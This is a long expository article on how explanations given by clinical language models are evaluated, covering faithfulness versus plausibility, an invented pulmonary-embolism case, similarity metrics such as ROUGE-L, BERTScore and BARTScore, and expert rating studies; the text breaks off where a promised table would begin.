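# Evaluating the explanations given by clinical language models

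## What a clinical explanation is and what could be measured

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text. Doctors, researchers and patients now use these models to answer health questions, read through records and suggest diagnoses. A model will usually give reasons along with its answer, either because the user asked for them or because its developers trained it to. Those reasons are its explanation, which many researchers call a "rationale". A doctor may rely on the explanation to check the answer, and a patient may rely on it to understand their condition, but there is no settled way to tell whether an explanation is good.

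Researchers have evaluated the explanations of clinical language models in several ways. Some compare the model's explanation with one that an expert wrote, while others ask doctors or a second language model to grade it. Some experiments delete parts of a patient's record to test whether the stated reasons affected the model's answer, and some trials track what readers decide after seeing the explanation. These methods measure different things, so an explanation that does well on one can do badly on another.

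### What gets explained, and in what form

The simplest case is an explanation of a diagnosis. In October 2024, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, gave ChatGPT a radiology report and asked whether the patient had Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, and what the evidence was. The model answered yes and listed the abnormal folds and the fat in the wall of the last part of the small bowel.

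Many studies use exam questions, which have an official right answer. The survey *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering* (2025) describes one such test, MedExQA. The model must explain its choice, and researchers compare its explanation with several reference explanations. In mental health research, the explanation is often for a label on a social media post. In *Towards Interpretable Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models* (2023), Yang, Ji and colleagues had models judge from a post whether its writer was likely to have a condition such as depression, and then explain the judgment. In *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (2025), Bolegave and Bhattacharya used 1,017 posts in which mental health professionals had highlighted the phrases that showed depression and identified the symptoms from a list of twelve.

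Studies also differ in whether the model answers or explains first, and this order determines whether the explanation could have affected the answer. Yang and colleagues told ChatGPT to return only yes or no and then to explain itself step by step. A language model writes from left to right, so the explanation could not have changed an answer that was already written. Other researchers ask for step-by-step reasoning first (a "chain of thought") and the answer at the end. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models for their reasoning, then for three to five key clinical factors, then for a single answer letter and a confidence score. In that order the reasons could affect the answer, but an experiment is needed to show whether they do.

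Some systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents, such as clinical guidelines, and then write an answer from the results, with references. Readers can look up the evidence, though Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2025) point out in *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare* that a poor search still brings in errors. *Holistic Artificial Intelligence in Medicine; improved performance and explainability* (2025) describes a system that explains its clinical predictions with references to the patient's own documents. The study scored the accuracy of the references separately from the factual correctness of the text, which is sensible because a genuine reference can accompany a false claim.

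Some explanations highlight parts of the input and add no new text. Atakishiyev and colleagues ran a tool called LIME on a program that had classed a chest imaging note as normal. LIME masks words at random, measures how the output changes, and gives each word a weight. The word "no" received the largest weight. A stricter design uses two neural networks, one to pick words out of the report and another to decide from those words alone. Atakishiyev and colleagues hold that this guarantees the picked words are the true reason for the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) are warier of designs claimed to be inherently interpretable, and argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a much-cited opinion piece on how to judge explanations, that such designs should face the same tests as any other. The deciding network certainly saw only the picked words, but how it used them remains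 unknown.

### An invented case

In an invented case, a woman is breathless two weeks after hip surgery. One leg is swollen below the knee, her chest X-ray is clear, and her hospital referral letter contains the words "suspected embolism". The correct diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lung.

An expert has written a reference explanation to compare with a model's: "Recent hip surgery and a swollen leg point to a clot, and the clear X-ray argues against pneumonia."

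Text P gives a correct explanation in different words: "An operation two weeks ago and one enlarged calf suggest pulmonary embolism; with normal lungs on imaging, infection is unlikely."

Text Q copies the reference explanation but ends "argues for pneumonia".

Two models answer "pulmonary embolism" and give the same explanation, P, word for word. An experimenter then deletes parts of the record and asks again. Model One changes its answer only when the surgery and the leg finding are both deleted. Model Two keeps its answer when both are deleted and changes it only when the letter's phrase "suspected embolism" is deleted.

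### Six properties that can come apart

An explanation is correct if its statements are medically true. P is correct, but one word in Q is wrong, because a clear X-ray is not evidence for pneumonia. A reader who trusted Q could treat the wrong illness.

Source consistency is whether an explanation's statements agree with the patient record or with a guideline. Some authors use "faithfulness" for this as well. Q is consistent with the record, which includes the operation, the swollen leg and the clear X-ray, but its inference is wrong. A medically sound statement can also fail this check if the record doesn't support it. For example, "Her racing pulse fits a clot" would fail because nobody recorded her pulse.

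Completeness is whether the explanation includes everything that matters to the decision. "She has just had surgery, which raises the risk of clots" is true and in the record, but it leaves out the leg and gives no reason to rule out pneumonia. What matters depends on the decision the reader faces. If the question is whether to start a blood thinner, her recent surgery also matters because it makes bleeding more likely, which neither P nor the reference explanation mentions. An expert's explanation is a convenient standard for comparison, but it can also be incomplete.

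An explanation can read well and still leave out a great deal. Bolegave and Bhattacharya had GPT-4.1 grade explanations by GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on criteria including clarity and logical structure. Every combination of model and prompt averaged above 4.9 out of 5, yet the same explanations included only 45% to 62% of the phrases that the professionals had highlighted. A good explanation may not need every phrase, so not every omission is a failure, but such uniformly high grades do not show what is missing.

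Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a reader. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what led the model to its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg emphasized this distinction because they saw many researchers blur it. In the invented case, P is equally plausible from both models because the text is the same, but it is not equally faithful. P names the two findings that Model One's answer depends on, though its remark about the lungs made no difference. Model Two gives the same explanation, but none of the findings in P affected its answer. The doctor who wrote "suspected embolism" therefore gets her own suspicion back from Model Two, with what looks like independent evidence for it.

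Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning. In such a case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, describe two medical versions of the problem, a correct answer that rests on spurious reasoning and a wrong answer with a persuasive rationale that misleads the patient. The review *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* lists the lack of tests for faithfulness as a gap in that field.

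The word "no", which LIME highlighted, has the opposite problem. If LIME is right, the word accurately explains how the program classified the note, but no doctor would accept it as a reason to call a chest normal.

An explanation is useful if it helps its reader make better decisions. This matters because patients benefit from good decisions, but it doesn't show that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give an invented example in which a system highlights words in its input as the "reasons" for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon trust the answers with better-looking highlights and reject the rest, so they do better at their task, even though none of the highlights reflect how the system decided. An explanation can also be faithful and useful but unconvincing. A faithful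 explanation from Model Two would be "the referral letter mentions an embolism". A doctor grading that as medical reasoning would mark it down, though it is the most useful thing she could learn about the answer, because she would then know to give the answer no extra weight.

### Why measurement is hard

One answer can have several good explanations. A consultant might explain the woman's diagnosis like this: "Clots often form in the leg veins after hip operations and travel to the lungs, which can look normal on film." This is as good as the reference explanation but shares few words with it. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* that free text may have no single correct version. Some researchers allow for this in their grading. In *MLlm-DR* (2025), a study of depression assessment, three raters with mental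 health training gave a rationale a 3 if they would have made the same assessment, a 2 for a "different perspective but similar conclusion", and a 1 if they rejected it.

Models differ from one another in much the same way. Bolla and colleagues gave their six models, including GPT-4o-mini and MedGemma-27B, 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Any two models chose the same answer 81% of the time on average. The clinical concepts they cited in support overlapped by only 8.8%, meaning that about one in eleven of the concepts cited by either model was cited by both. Part of that gap may be vocabulary, if one model writes "leg swelling" where another writes "oedema". The rest could be bad reasoning or a different good explanation, and the overlap figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

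The text also does not show the process that produced it. Even a medical expert could not tell from P whether Model One or Model Two had written it. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection at all, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Atakishiyev and colleagues observe that a language model produces its explanation as it produces everything else, by choosing probable next words, and that nothing in this procedure ties the words to whatever decided the answer. An explanation may still be faithful, but finding out takes an experiment on the model. Such experiments can also mislead, because an experimenter who deleted one finding at a time would see no change in Model One's answer and might wrongly conclude that neither the surgery nor the leg affected it.

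The same prompt also produces different text from run to run, because most systems choose partly at random among the likely next words. Bolla and colleagues asked each question ten times. Depending on the model, between 73% and 96% of the runs gave the same answer, but the lists of key concepts behind those answers overlapped by only about 3% to 14% from one run to another. So a doctor who approves an explanation has approved only one of many the model could have produced, and a colleague who asks the same question may get a different one. A study that grades one explanation per case can't measure this variation. McKinney and colleagues recommend repeated runs to reveal it and fixed settings to reduce it.

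Readers need different explanations. P would be enough for a hospital doctor. The woman may not know what an embolism is, and she probably wants to hear how dangerous it is and what happens next. A regulator would care most about the letter. Mesinovic and colleagues similarly argue that an explanation that satisfies a machine learning expert may give nurses and regulators nothing they can act on. Atakishiyev and colleagues think doctors should get a general impression first and then the detailed evidence, because clinical reasoning follows that order.

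Afolabi and colleagues collected answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 questions that people had posted on a public medical forum. Five physicians graded the answers for medical accuracy, logical consistency, completeness, urgency and potential harm. Ten lay people graded the same answers for how easy they were to understand and act on, and how trustworthy they seemed. Neither set of grades can replace the other, and an average of the two would not represent the judgment of either group.

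Medical schools have graded students' reasoning for decades, but they have no standard definition of it that could be used here. Young, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Mapping clinical reasoning literature across the health professions*, reviewed 625 papers from 1968 to 2014 and found that only 37% used the phrase "clinical reasoning". They counted 110 other terms for it. When pairs of reviewers first checked which papers belonged in the review, they agreed on between 14% and 71%, which they attributed partly to their different ideas of what clinical reasoning is.

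Gordon, Rencic and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions*, give "judgment" as an example of a term with more than one meaning. Some surgical researchers have used it to mean respect for tissue, and measured it by how much force a trainee applies. In nursing it has meant the outcome of a reasoning process. Gordon and colleagues do not think there is one correct definition, and ask assessors to state what they are assessing, in particular whether it is the process of reasoning or its result. A supervisor can ask a student follow-up questions and watch the student work, but a language model's written explanation may be the only evidence anyone has of its reasoning process, and it may be misleading.

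Reviews from 2025 and 2026 find no standard measure. Mesinovic and colleagues call for shared benchmarks, and *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) describes the practice in 71 studies with human raters as "insufficiently standardized". McKinney and colleagues advise against looking for a single universal metric, and *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) found no single instrument that captures clinical reasoning.

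### Ratings and correlations

In the meantime, much of the evidence comes as ratings and correlations. On a rating scale, a person records a judgement as a grade, most often a whole number from 1 to 5 (a Likert scale). The numbers mean little without their labels. A 3 is the midpoint of a 1-to-5 scale, full agreement in *MLlm-DR*, and "approaching human performance" on the 0-to-3 scale that Yang and colleagues used in 2023.

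Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman correlation measures how closely they rank items in the same order. Both run from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation. Researchers use them mostly to check an automatic score against human grades, as Yang and colleagues did on 163 explanations. Neither measures whether the scores themselves agree. If one doctor grades three explanations 1, 2 and 3, and another grades them 3, 4 and 5, both correlations are 1 even though the doctors disagree on every grade.

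## Comparing an explanation with another text: ROUGE, BERTScore and BARTScore

The easiest way to grade an explanation is to have a computer compare it with a text that people already trust, usually a reference explanation. No doctor has to read anything, so a researcher can score 100,000 explanations almost as easily as ten. ROUGE, BERTScore and BARTScore come from research on machine translation and automatic summaries, where a human version of the text normally exists. ROUGE counts shared words, BERTScore compares the meanings of words, and BARTScore uses a language model to calculate how probable one text is given the other.

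### ROUGE-L

ROUGE-L, one of several versions of ROUGE, uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. Dividing the length of that series by the number of words in the model's explanation gives precision, and dividing it by the number of words in the reference gives recall. Researchers usually report the harmonic mean of the two (F1), which runs from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical texts.

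The reference explanation for the breathless woman has 18 words, counting "X-ray" as one. Text Q, which wrongly treats her clear X-ray as evidence for pneumonia, also has 18, and 17 of them match in order. Precision and recall are both 17/18, so Q scores 0.94. Text P, which is right, has 20 words and shares only "and" with the reference. Its precision is 1/20 and its recall is 1/18, so it scores about 0.05. The consultant's explanation, which is as good as the reference, scores 0.21 from four matching words: "hip", "and", "to" and "the".

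Using several reference explanations per question, as in MedExQA, would make it more likely that one of them shares some of P's wording, but it would not help with Q, which would still match the first reference almost perfectly.

ROUGE-L makes more sense when the explanation is supposed to be a quotation. Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2024), in *Explainable depression symptom detection in social media*, trained models to flag posts that showed a symptom of depression and to copy out the words that showed it. Annotators had already marked those words, which served as the reference. On the combined dataset, the best model reached a ROUGE-L of 0.57. Two psychologists and a speech therapist then read 209 of its explanations and individually judged 73%, 53% and 77% of them relevant. Nobody could have worked out these percentages from the ROUGE-L score. One explanation they rejected quoted a line about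 thoughts of somebody's death, which is related to suicidal ideas but gave no evidence that the writer had any.

### BERTScore

BERT is an older language model that turns each word into a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings in context get similar lists. BERTScore pairs every word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities, again in both directions. "Operation" would pair with "surgery" and "calf" with "leg", so P would score far above the 0.05 it gets from ROUGE-L. Q would very probably still score higher, because seventeen of its words have an identical match in the reference and the remaining word, "for", pairs with "against", which occurs in much the same contexts.

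BERTScore also tends to stay in a narrow band whatever the quality of the text. In 2023, Yang and colleagues computed it for explanations that ChatGPT and InstructGPT-3, an older and smaller model, wrote for the same 121 social media posts. In the version that uses RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, ChatGPT's explanations averaged 0.834 and InstructGPT-3's averaged 0.814. Human raters found a much larger difference, giving ChatGPT more than 2.5 on average and InstructGPT-3 less than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. Many of InstructGPT-3's outputs were a diagnosis with no explanation.

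### BARTScore

BART is a language model that reads one text and writes another, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step BART assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, turned these probabilities into a grade. They give BART a text x. Then, instead of letting it write freely, they take it through an existing text y and record the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next. If y follows naturally from x, the probabilities are high. The score is the average of their logarithms:

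BARTScore(x → y) = (1/m) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | y₁, x) + … + log p(yₘ | y₁ … yₘ₋₁, x)]

Here m is the number of tokens in y, and each p is the probability of one token given x and the tokens before it in y. The original formula weights each token separately, but Yuan and colleagues set all the weights equal. *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) writes the result as the average above.

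Suppose y has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.61 and −2.30, which average −1.54. This corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.2 per token. A text scores 0 if BART predicts it with certainty, and below 0 otherwise.

Weighting all words equally is awkward in medicine, where one word can reverse the meaning. Yuan and colleagues tried ignoring common words and giving rare words more weight, but neither worked better on their data. Suppose that BART, given the reference explanation, assigns "against" a probability of 0.9 and "for" a probability of 0.01. If each word is one token, the swap lowers Q's score by only 0.25, because the average spreads the penalty over 18 tokens. P would probably lose much more, because few of its words are easy to predict from the reference.

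The score also depends on which text BART reads and which it predicts. Yuan and colleagues describe four uses:

- **Source to text.** BART reads the source, such as a patient record, and predicts the explanation. They call this "faithfulness", but it is an estimate of source consistency, since it involves no information about how the model reached its answer. It needs no reference explanation.
- **Reference to text.** BART reads the expert's explanation and predicts the model's. They call this precision, and it penalises statements that the reference gives no reason to expect.
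- **Text to reference.** BART reads the model's explanation and predicts the expert's. They call this recall, and it penalises omissions.
- **Both of the last two, averaged.** They call this the F score.

The incomplete explanation "She has just had surgery, which raises the risk of clots" might score reasonably well from reference to text. It should score badly from text to reference, because nothing in it would lead BART to assign a high probability to mentions of a swollen leg or a clear X-ray. A study that reports "BARTScore" without the direction therefore leaves unclear what it measured.

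BARTScore can also use different versions of BART. Yuan and colleagues tested the original model, one with extra training (fine-tuning) on news summaries, and one with further training on 30,000 examples from a collection of paraphrases. They also tried adding short phrases such as "in other words" between the two texts. Their 16 datasets covered summaries, translations, and short descriptions of restaurants and hotels, but none was medical. BARTScore beat the existing scores in 16 of 22 comparisons.

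One test of BARTScore used 373 sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect summary. Given the source, the version trained on news summaries scored the correct summary higher 83.6% of the time, compared with 83.9% for people and 58.7% for ROUGE-L. So BARTScore can detect a false statement when it has the source and the error resembles those in news summaries. Extra training on paraphrases reduced its figure to 78.8%. On 239 summaries from a different news collection, the best version's scores had a correlation of only 0.18 with human ratings of factual accuracy. This may be partly because a version of BART wrote those summaries, and BART could easily assign high probabilities to mistakes made by a near-copy of itself.

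### Why a bare score means little

A BARTScore of −3 is neither good nor bad in itself. Rare words lower the score, so a correct explanation with an unusual drug name can score below a vague one. The score also depends on the version of BART. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) scored the same GPT-4 explanations at −3.02 with the news version and −3.70 with the paraphrase version.

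Some researchers rescale BARTScores. *Improving LLM-Powered EDA Assistants with RAFT* (2025), a study of assistants for chip designers, describes the raw scores as difficult to explain. It divides the reference's score, computed with that same reference as BART's input, by the score of the model's text. If the reference scores −0.5 and the model's text scores −2.5, the result is 0.2. The result is always between 0 and 1, but it is a ratio of two logarithms, and nobody has shown what ratio a safe explanation needs. A BARTScore is informative only when compared with another from the same version, in the same direction, on the same cases. Even then, someone has to check that the better explanation gets the higher score.

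### Testing the scores against people

Yang and colleagues ran such a check in their 2023 study, using ChatGPT's (gpt-3.5-turbo) explanations of its judgments about depression and stress. Three annotators graded each explanation from 0 to 3 on fluency, reliability, completeness and overall quality, and a domain expert examined the grades. The explanations covered 163 posts, of which ChatGPT had classified 121 correctly and 42 incorrectly. The team also graded InstructGPT-3's explanations for the 121 correctly classified posts. They calculated the Pearson correlation between each automatic score and the human grades. The table shows some of the correlations with overall quality. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words in any order, and MentalRoBERTa is a version of RoBERTa with extra training on mental-health text.

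| Score | ChatGPT, 121 correct classifications | ChatGPT, 42 wrong classifications | InstructGPT-3, 121 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.351 | 0.315 | 0.433 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.361 | 0.352 | 0.295 |
| BERTScore (BERT) | 0.172 | 0.180 | 0.481 |
| BERTScore (MentalRoBERTa) | 0.260 | 0.373 | 0.373 |
| BARTScore | 0.428 | −0.044 | 0.194 |

BARTScore had the highest correlation in the first column, 0.428, and did better on fluency alone, at 0.590. But a correlation of 0.428 accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the human grades, and the lead over ROUGE-L is small for 121 explanations. On completeness, BARTScore's correlation was 0.406 and ROUGE-1's was 0.400. The raters' agreement on overall quality was only fair, which may explain some of the shortfall, because no score can track noisy grades closely.

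When ChatGPT had the classification wrong, BARTScore's correlation with quality disappeared. Forty-two explanations is a small sample, but if the true correlations in the two groups were equal, a gap this wide would appear in fewer than one in a hundred samples. The correlation may have disappeared because ChatGPT's explanations of its wrong answers were about as fluent as the others, although human graders gave more than half of them less than 1 out of 3 for reliability. In one case, the writer of a post was quoting a girl who couldn't leave an unfaithful boyfriend. ChatGPT attributed the girl's distress to the writer, concluded that the writer was severely stressed, and supported this with details from the post about running away and being blocked online. The explanation is fluent and on topic, and it reuses the post's own material, so little in it would lower a similarity score.

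This is a serious limitation in practice because a doctor or researcher with a new case doesn't know whether the model has classified it correctly. Explanations of wrong answers most need a warning, but BARTScore didn't flag them in this test.

In the third column, for InstructGPT-3's explanations, BERTScore with BERT had the strongest correlation of the five, although it had the weakest on ChatGPT's correct answers. BARTScore fell to 0.194. Yang and colleagues point out that so many of InstructGPT-3's outputs contained no explanation that a metric could do well just by detecting this. The best metric therefore depended on which model had written the explanations. Only ROUGE-1, the crudest of the five, stayed above 0.3 in every column.

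Yang and colleagues don't explicitly say which text they compared the explanations with, but it was most likely the original post. The paper describes no expert-written explanations for the 163 posts, only a few examples that experts wrote for use in prompts. The annotators' instructions treat the post as the correct reference. Yang and colleagues also suggest that ROUGE did well on the wrong classifications because it can detect parts of the post that the explanation leaves out. If the comparison text was the post, the 0.428 shows how well resemblance to the patient's own words correlates with quality, not how well BARTScore works when the comparison text is an expert's explanation.

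### How BARTScore spread in mental-health research

A few months later, much the same team used BARTScore in this way in *MentaLLaMA* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2023). They had ChatGPT write explanations for 105,000 samples, mostly social media posts, and trained an open model, also called MentaLLaMA, on most of them. They chose BARTScore to grade explanations because the earlier study had found that it correlated best with human ratings. But this time they compared ChatGPT's explanations with 350 written by experts, so the earlier correlation may not apply.

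The choice of comparison text affected the results in other ways. ChatGPT's explanations scored higher when its prompt included examples by experts. The examples came from the same set of 350, which all followed one template, so part of the gain could be imitation of the format. The main benchmark had about 19,000 test samples, far more than the experts had covered, and its comparison texts seem to have been ChatGPT's explanations. A high score on that benchmark mostly shows that a model writes like ChatGPT, as MentaLLaMA had learned to do.

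The team also had experts rate 200 of MentaLLaMA's explanations. Measured by BARTScore against the expert-written set, MentaLLaMA had scored roughly level with ChatGPT and GPT-4 in most of the tasks. The raters also found it comparable to ChatGPT in consistency and reliability, but they placed it well below ChatGPT in "professionality" (whether the evidence made sense psychologically). The comparison is a little unfair to MentaLLaMA, because ChatGPT had the correct label in its prompt when it wrote the rated explanations. Even so, professional judgment is a large part of what people want from a clinical explanation, and the BARTScore results had shown no such gap. The team wrote that BARTScore's moderate correlation with human ratings made their conclusions less reliable.

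The review *Large Language Models in Mental Health Care* (2024) lists five studies that used BERTScore, BARTScore or a similar score based on GPT-3. It classes these scores as measures of language, which seems right, and classes accuracy as a measure of mental-health performance. *MentalGLM Series* (October 2024), which introduced models for Chinese social media, reported expert ratings of 100 explanations for consistency, reliability and professionality.

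BARTScore is still in use outside medicine. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), a study of how compressing a model affects its explanations, used it in both directions against human explanations as a measure of plausibility. This is a loose use of the word, because comparing two texts doesn't involve a reader. P would convince most doctors, though it shares only one word with its reference. The study also used TIGERScore, which doesn't need a reference. It uses a second language model to find errors and subtracts 0.5 to 5 points for each.

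### Exam questions and difficult cases

Chen and colleagues tested a wider range of scores, using questions from general medicine. They collected 308 questions in the style of the US licensing exam from Medbullets, a study website, and 1,524 difficult real cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA). Both sets included explanations by medical professionals. The seven models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and two medical models, MedAlpaca and Meerkat. For this part of the study, the prompt gave each model the correct answer and asked why it was right and the other options wrong. The explanations were therefore arguments for a given answer and could not show how the model would have reached an answer itself.

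BARTScore ranked PaLM 2 first and GPT-4 sixth of seven on both sets. On the exam questions, the news version gave PaLM 2 a score of −2.39 and GPT-4 a score of −3.02. ROUGE-L and BERTScore ranked GPT-4 second on the same questions, just behind GPT-3.5. Chen and colleagues read PaLM 2's explanations and found that they discussed every option without saying precisely why it was right or wrong. Such general remarks are easy to predict, which may be why they scored well.

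Human raters rated GPT-4's explanations higher than PaLM 2's, the reverse of their BARTScore ranking. Chen and colleagues recruited people with a master's or doctoral degree in medicine or healthcare through Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants. Three of them rated each explanation by the two models for 30 of the exam questions. GPT-4 averaged 3.35 for completeness and PaLM 2 averaged 2.67. The differences in correctness (4.45 and 4.35) and relevance (4.61 and 4.53) were small.

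Chen and colleagues also calculated how each automatic score correlated with the human ratings of GPT-4's 30 explanations. BARTScore's correlations were between −0.20 and 0.17, depending on the version and the quality rated. ROUGE-L's correlation was −0.28 with completeness and almost exactly zero with correctness and relevance.

These figures are weak evidence because they come from only 30 explanations. With a sample that size, a correlation between about −0.36 and 0.36 is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The study reports 33 correlations, so one or two would be expected to reach significance by chance, and one did. It was a correlation of −0.37 between completeness and a score for consistency with the question, meaning that the score tended to be higher for less complete explanations. For correctness, the data are compatible with both no relation and a fairly strong one,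 because a measured correlation of 0.17 on 30 items could come from a true value between about −0.2 and 0.5. The data do rule out a strong positive relation between BARTScore and completeness.

Low correlations are also to be expected here because all 30 explanations came from one model and the raters considered nearly all of them correct. The grades therefore barely vary, which leaves little for a score to correlate with.

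### A version trained on hospital reports

The best result for BARTScore in medicine comes from a study with a much wider spread of quality. A PET scan shows how tissues take up a radioactive tracer, and the report on it ends with an "impression", where the physician summarises and interprets the findings. In *Automatic Personalized Impression Generation for PET Reports Using Large Language Models*, Tie, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained twelve models to write impressions, using 37,370 reports from their own institution. For 200 reports, a nuclear medicine physician graded the impressions of four models, chosen to range from weak to strong, on a five-point scale. The team then compared 30 automatic scoring methods with the physician's grades.

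Ordinary BARTScore had a Spearman correlation of 0.474 with the grades, and ROUGE-L had 0.398. After the team trained BART further on their PET reports, BARTScore's correlation rose to 0.568, the highest of the 30. A second physician graded 20 of the cases, and the two physicians' grades correlated at 0.654. The further-trained BARTScore therefore agreed with the first physician almost as well as the second physician did, although 20 cases give only a rough estimate of the physicians' agreement.

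Training on local documents helped, which is probably the most useful finding here for anyone with thousands of reports to train on. The benefit may not carry over to explanations. Impressions have a standard form and vocabulary, and the hospital already has a physician's version of each one. Explanations of diagnoses vary much more in content and wording, and few hospitals have an archive of them.

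Even with impressions, the reference text reflects one physician's habits. In a later part of the study, three physicians rated the usefulness of their own original impressions at an average of 4.75 out of 5, and that of other physicians' impressions at 4.03. The models had learned to imitate individual physicians, and the best model's impressions in the reader's own style got 4.08. A score that compares a text with one physician's impression will penalise a colleague's acceptable version. When the team tried the best model on 100 reports from outside their institution, ROUGE-L fell by 29%. Some of that drop may be due to worse content, but the model was still writing in the style of the team's own physicians and the reference impressions were by physicians elsewhere, so ROUGE-L can't separate the effects of content and style.

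The model with the best automatic scores also made factual errors. Physicians rating their own cases gave its impressions 2.58 out of 3 for factual correctness, compared with 2.97 for the original impressions.

### Models can be ranked, single texts cannot

Studies of clinical summarization, a related task, mostly find weaker correlations than the PET study did. The systematic review *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models in Electronic Health Record* cites work in which ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.16 with a summary's correctness and 0.22 with its completeness. For BERTScore, both correlations were 0.18. Using either score to decide which summaries to trust would be only slightly better than guessing.

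Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, had six open models, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, summarise the Russian-language records of 30 patients for a radiologist. Groups of three radiologists agreed on grades for each of the 180 summaries. The team had no ideal summaries to compare with, so it computed the automatic scores against the patients' records. The models' average BERTScores ranged only from 0.72 to 0.77, while their average completeness grades ranged from 2.30 to 3.93 out of 5. Borisov and colleagues concluded that automatic scores were poorly suited to the task, but their results are more mixed than that conclusion suggests.

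But their averages put the models in nearly the right order. The model with the lowest BERTScore also had the lowest completeness, the next two were in the same order on both, and the remaining three scored highest on both, in a slightly different order. The rank correlation across the six models is about 0.9. Six models are few, and BERTScores to two decimal places are coarse, but averages over many texts can evidently be informative where a single score isn't. Even a model with a high average can have other faults, though. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest of the six, tied for the highest BERTScore and had the best completeness, but it was among the worst for padding its summaries with irrelevant material.

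These scores can also show that a model has stopped writing sensible text, or that an update has made its output much worse. In the study by Chen and colleagues, MedAlpaca often produced fragments of the question instead of an explanation, and ROUGE-L, BERTScore and BARTScore all ranked it last. In the study by Yang and colleagues, average BARTScores were −4.05 for ChatGPT's explanations of correct answers, −4.46 for its explanations of wrong ones and −4.95 for InstructGPT-3's, the order a person would choose. However, most of the tests used models from 2024 or earlier, and current models seldom fail in such obvious ways. The newer models that Bolegave and Bhattacharya tested in 2025 wrote clearly but left out much of the evidence, and a single similarity score can't show what is missing.

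One alternative is to compare each explanation with the professionals' annotations instead of another explanation, as Bolegave and Bhattacharya did. They measured what share of the highlighted phrases it included and how well the symptoms it mentioned matched the annotated list, then combined these with a coherence grade in a weighted sum. P would score much better this way, because a list of findings can accept "one enlarged calf" for "swollen leg". Q would also score well. It would get full marks for its findings because it mentions the surgery, the leg and the clear X-ray, even though it says the X-ray "argues for pneumonia", an error a doctor would notice on a first reading.

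## Rating by experts

A doctor notices the error in Q because she knows what a clear X-ray means. Similarity scores don't draw on this knowledge, which is the main reason researchers ask people with medical training to grade explanations. The practice is older than language models. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Summarization Tasks in the Medical Domain* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes several forms for grading doctors' own notes. One of them, the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, has nine questions on the quality of a note. Another, Revised-IDEA, has four questions on the reasoning in a note, and the grader answers three of them by counting, for instance to check whether the note includes enough objective findings. Researchers have since used both forms to compare notes by clinicians with notes by models.

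Croxford and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard for judging the output of language models, meaning the measure that researchers use to check other measures. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues expect this to remain true in the near future (*A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, 2024). They argue that automatic measures can't assess whether a text is accurate and useful enough for clinical work, and they don't trust language models to grade one another.

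### How a rating study works

In *Interpretable Differential Diagnosis with Dual-Inference Large Language Models* (2024), a model proposed possible diagnoses for each patient and explained them. Two physicians read each case and graded the explanations for correctness, completeness and usefulness, and a third settled disagreements. Many rating studies use a similar design, but they differ in details that can change the result.

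Researchers use the word "expert" loosely. The four kidney specialists who graded the kidney cases in *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Yano, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2026) clearly qualify. *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,600 "expert-physician annotations", but two of its four raters were senior interns with four and a half years of medical education. The online raters in the study by Chen and colleagues had health-related degrees but may never have diagnosed a patient, and might well miss the mistake in Q.

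Some studies use raters with no medical training. Tam and colleagues describe one that recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and had seven of them grade each of 2,995 sentences. Lay raters are a reasonable choice for judging whether patients will find a text easy to read.

Raters usually see the patient's case and the explanation, and sometimes the correct diagnosis too. In a blinded study, they don't know whether a doctor or a model wrote the text. Style can reveal the writer, so in *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put every text into a uniform style before physicians graded it. This removes one source of bias, but it also means the physicians never graded the models' own wording.

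Croxford and colleagues list several ways to turn a reader's opinion into a number. The table shows how Q would probably fare under some of them and in a direct comparison of two texts.

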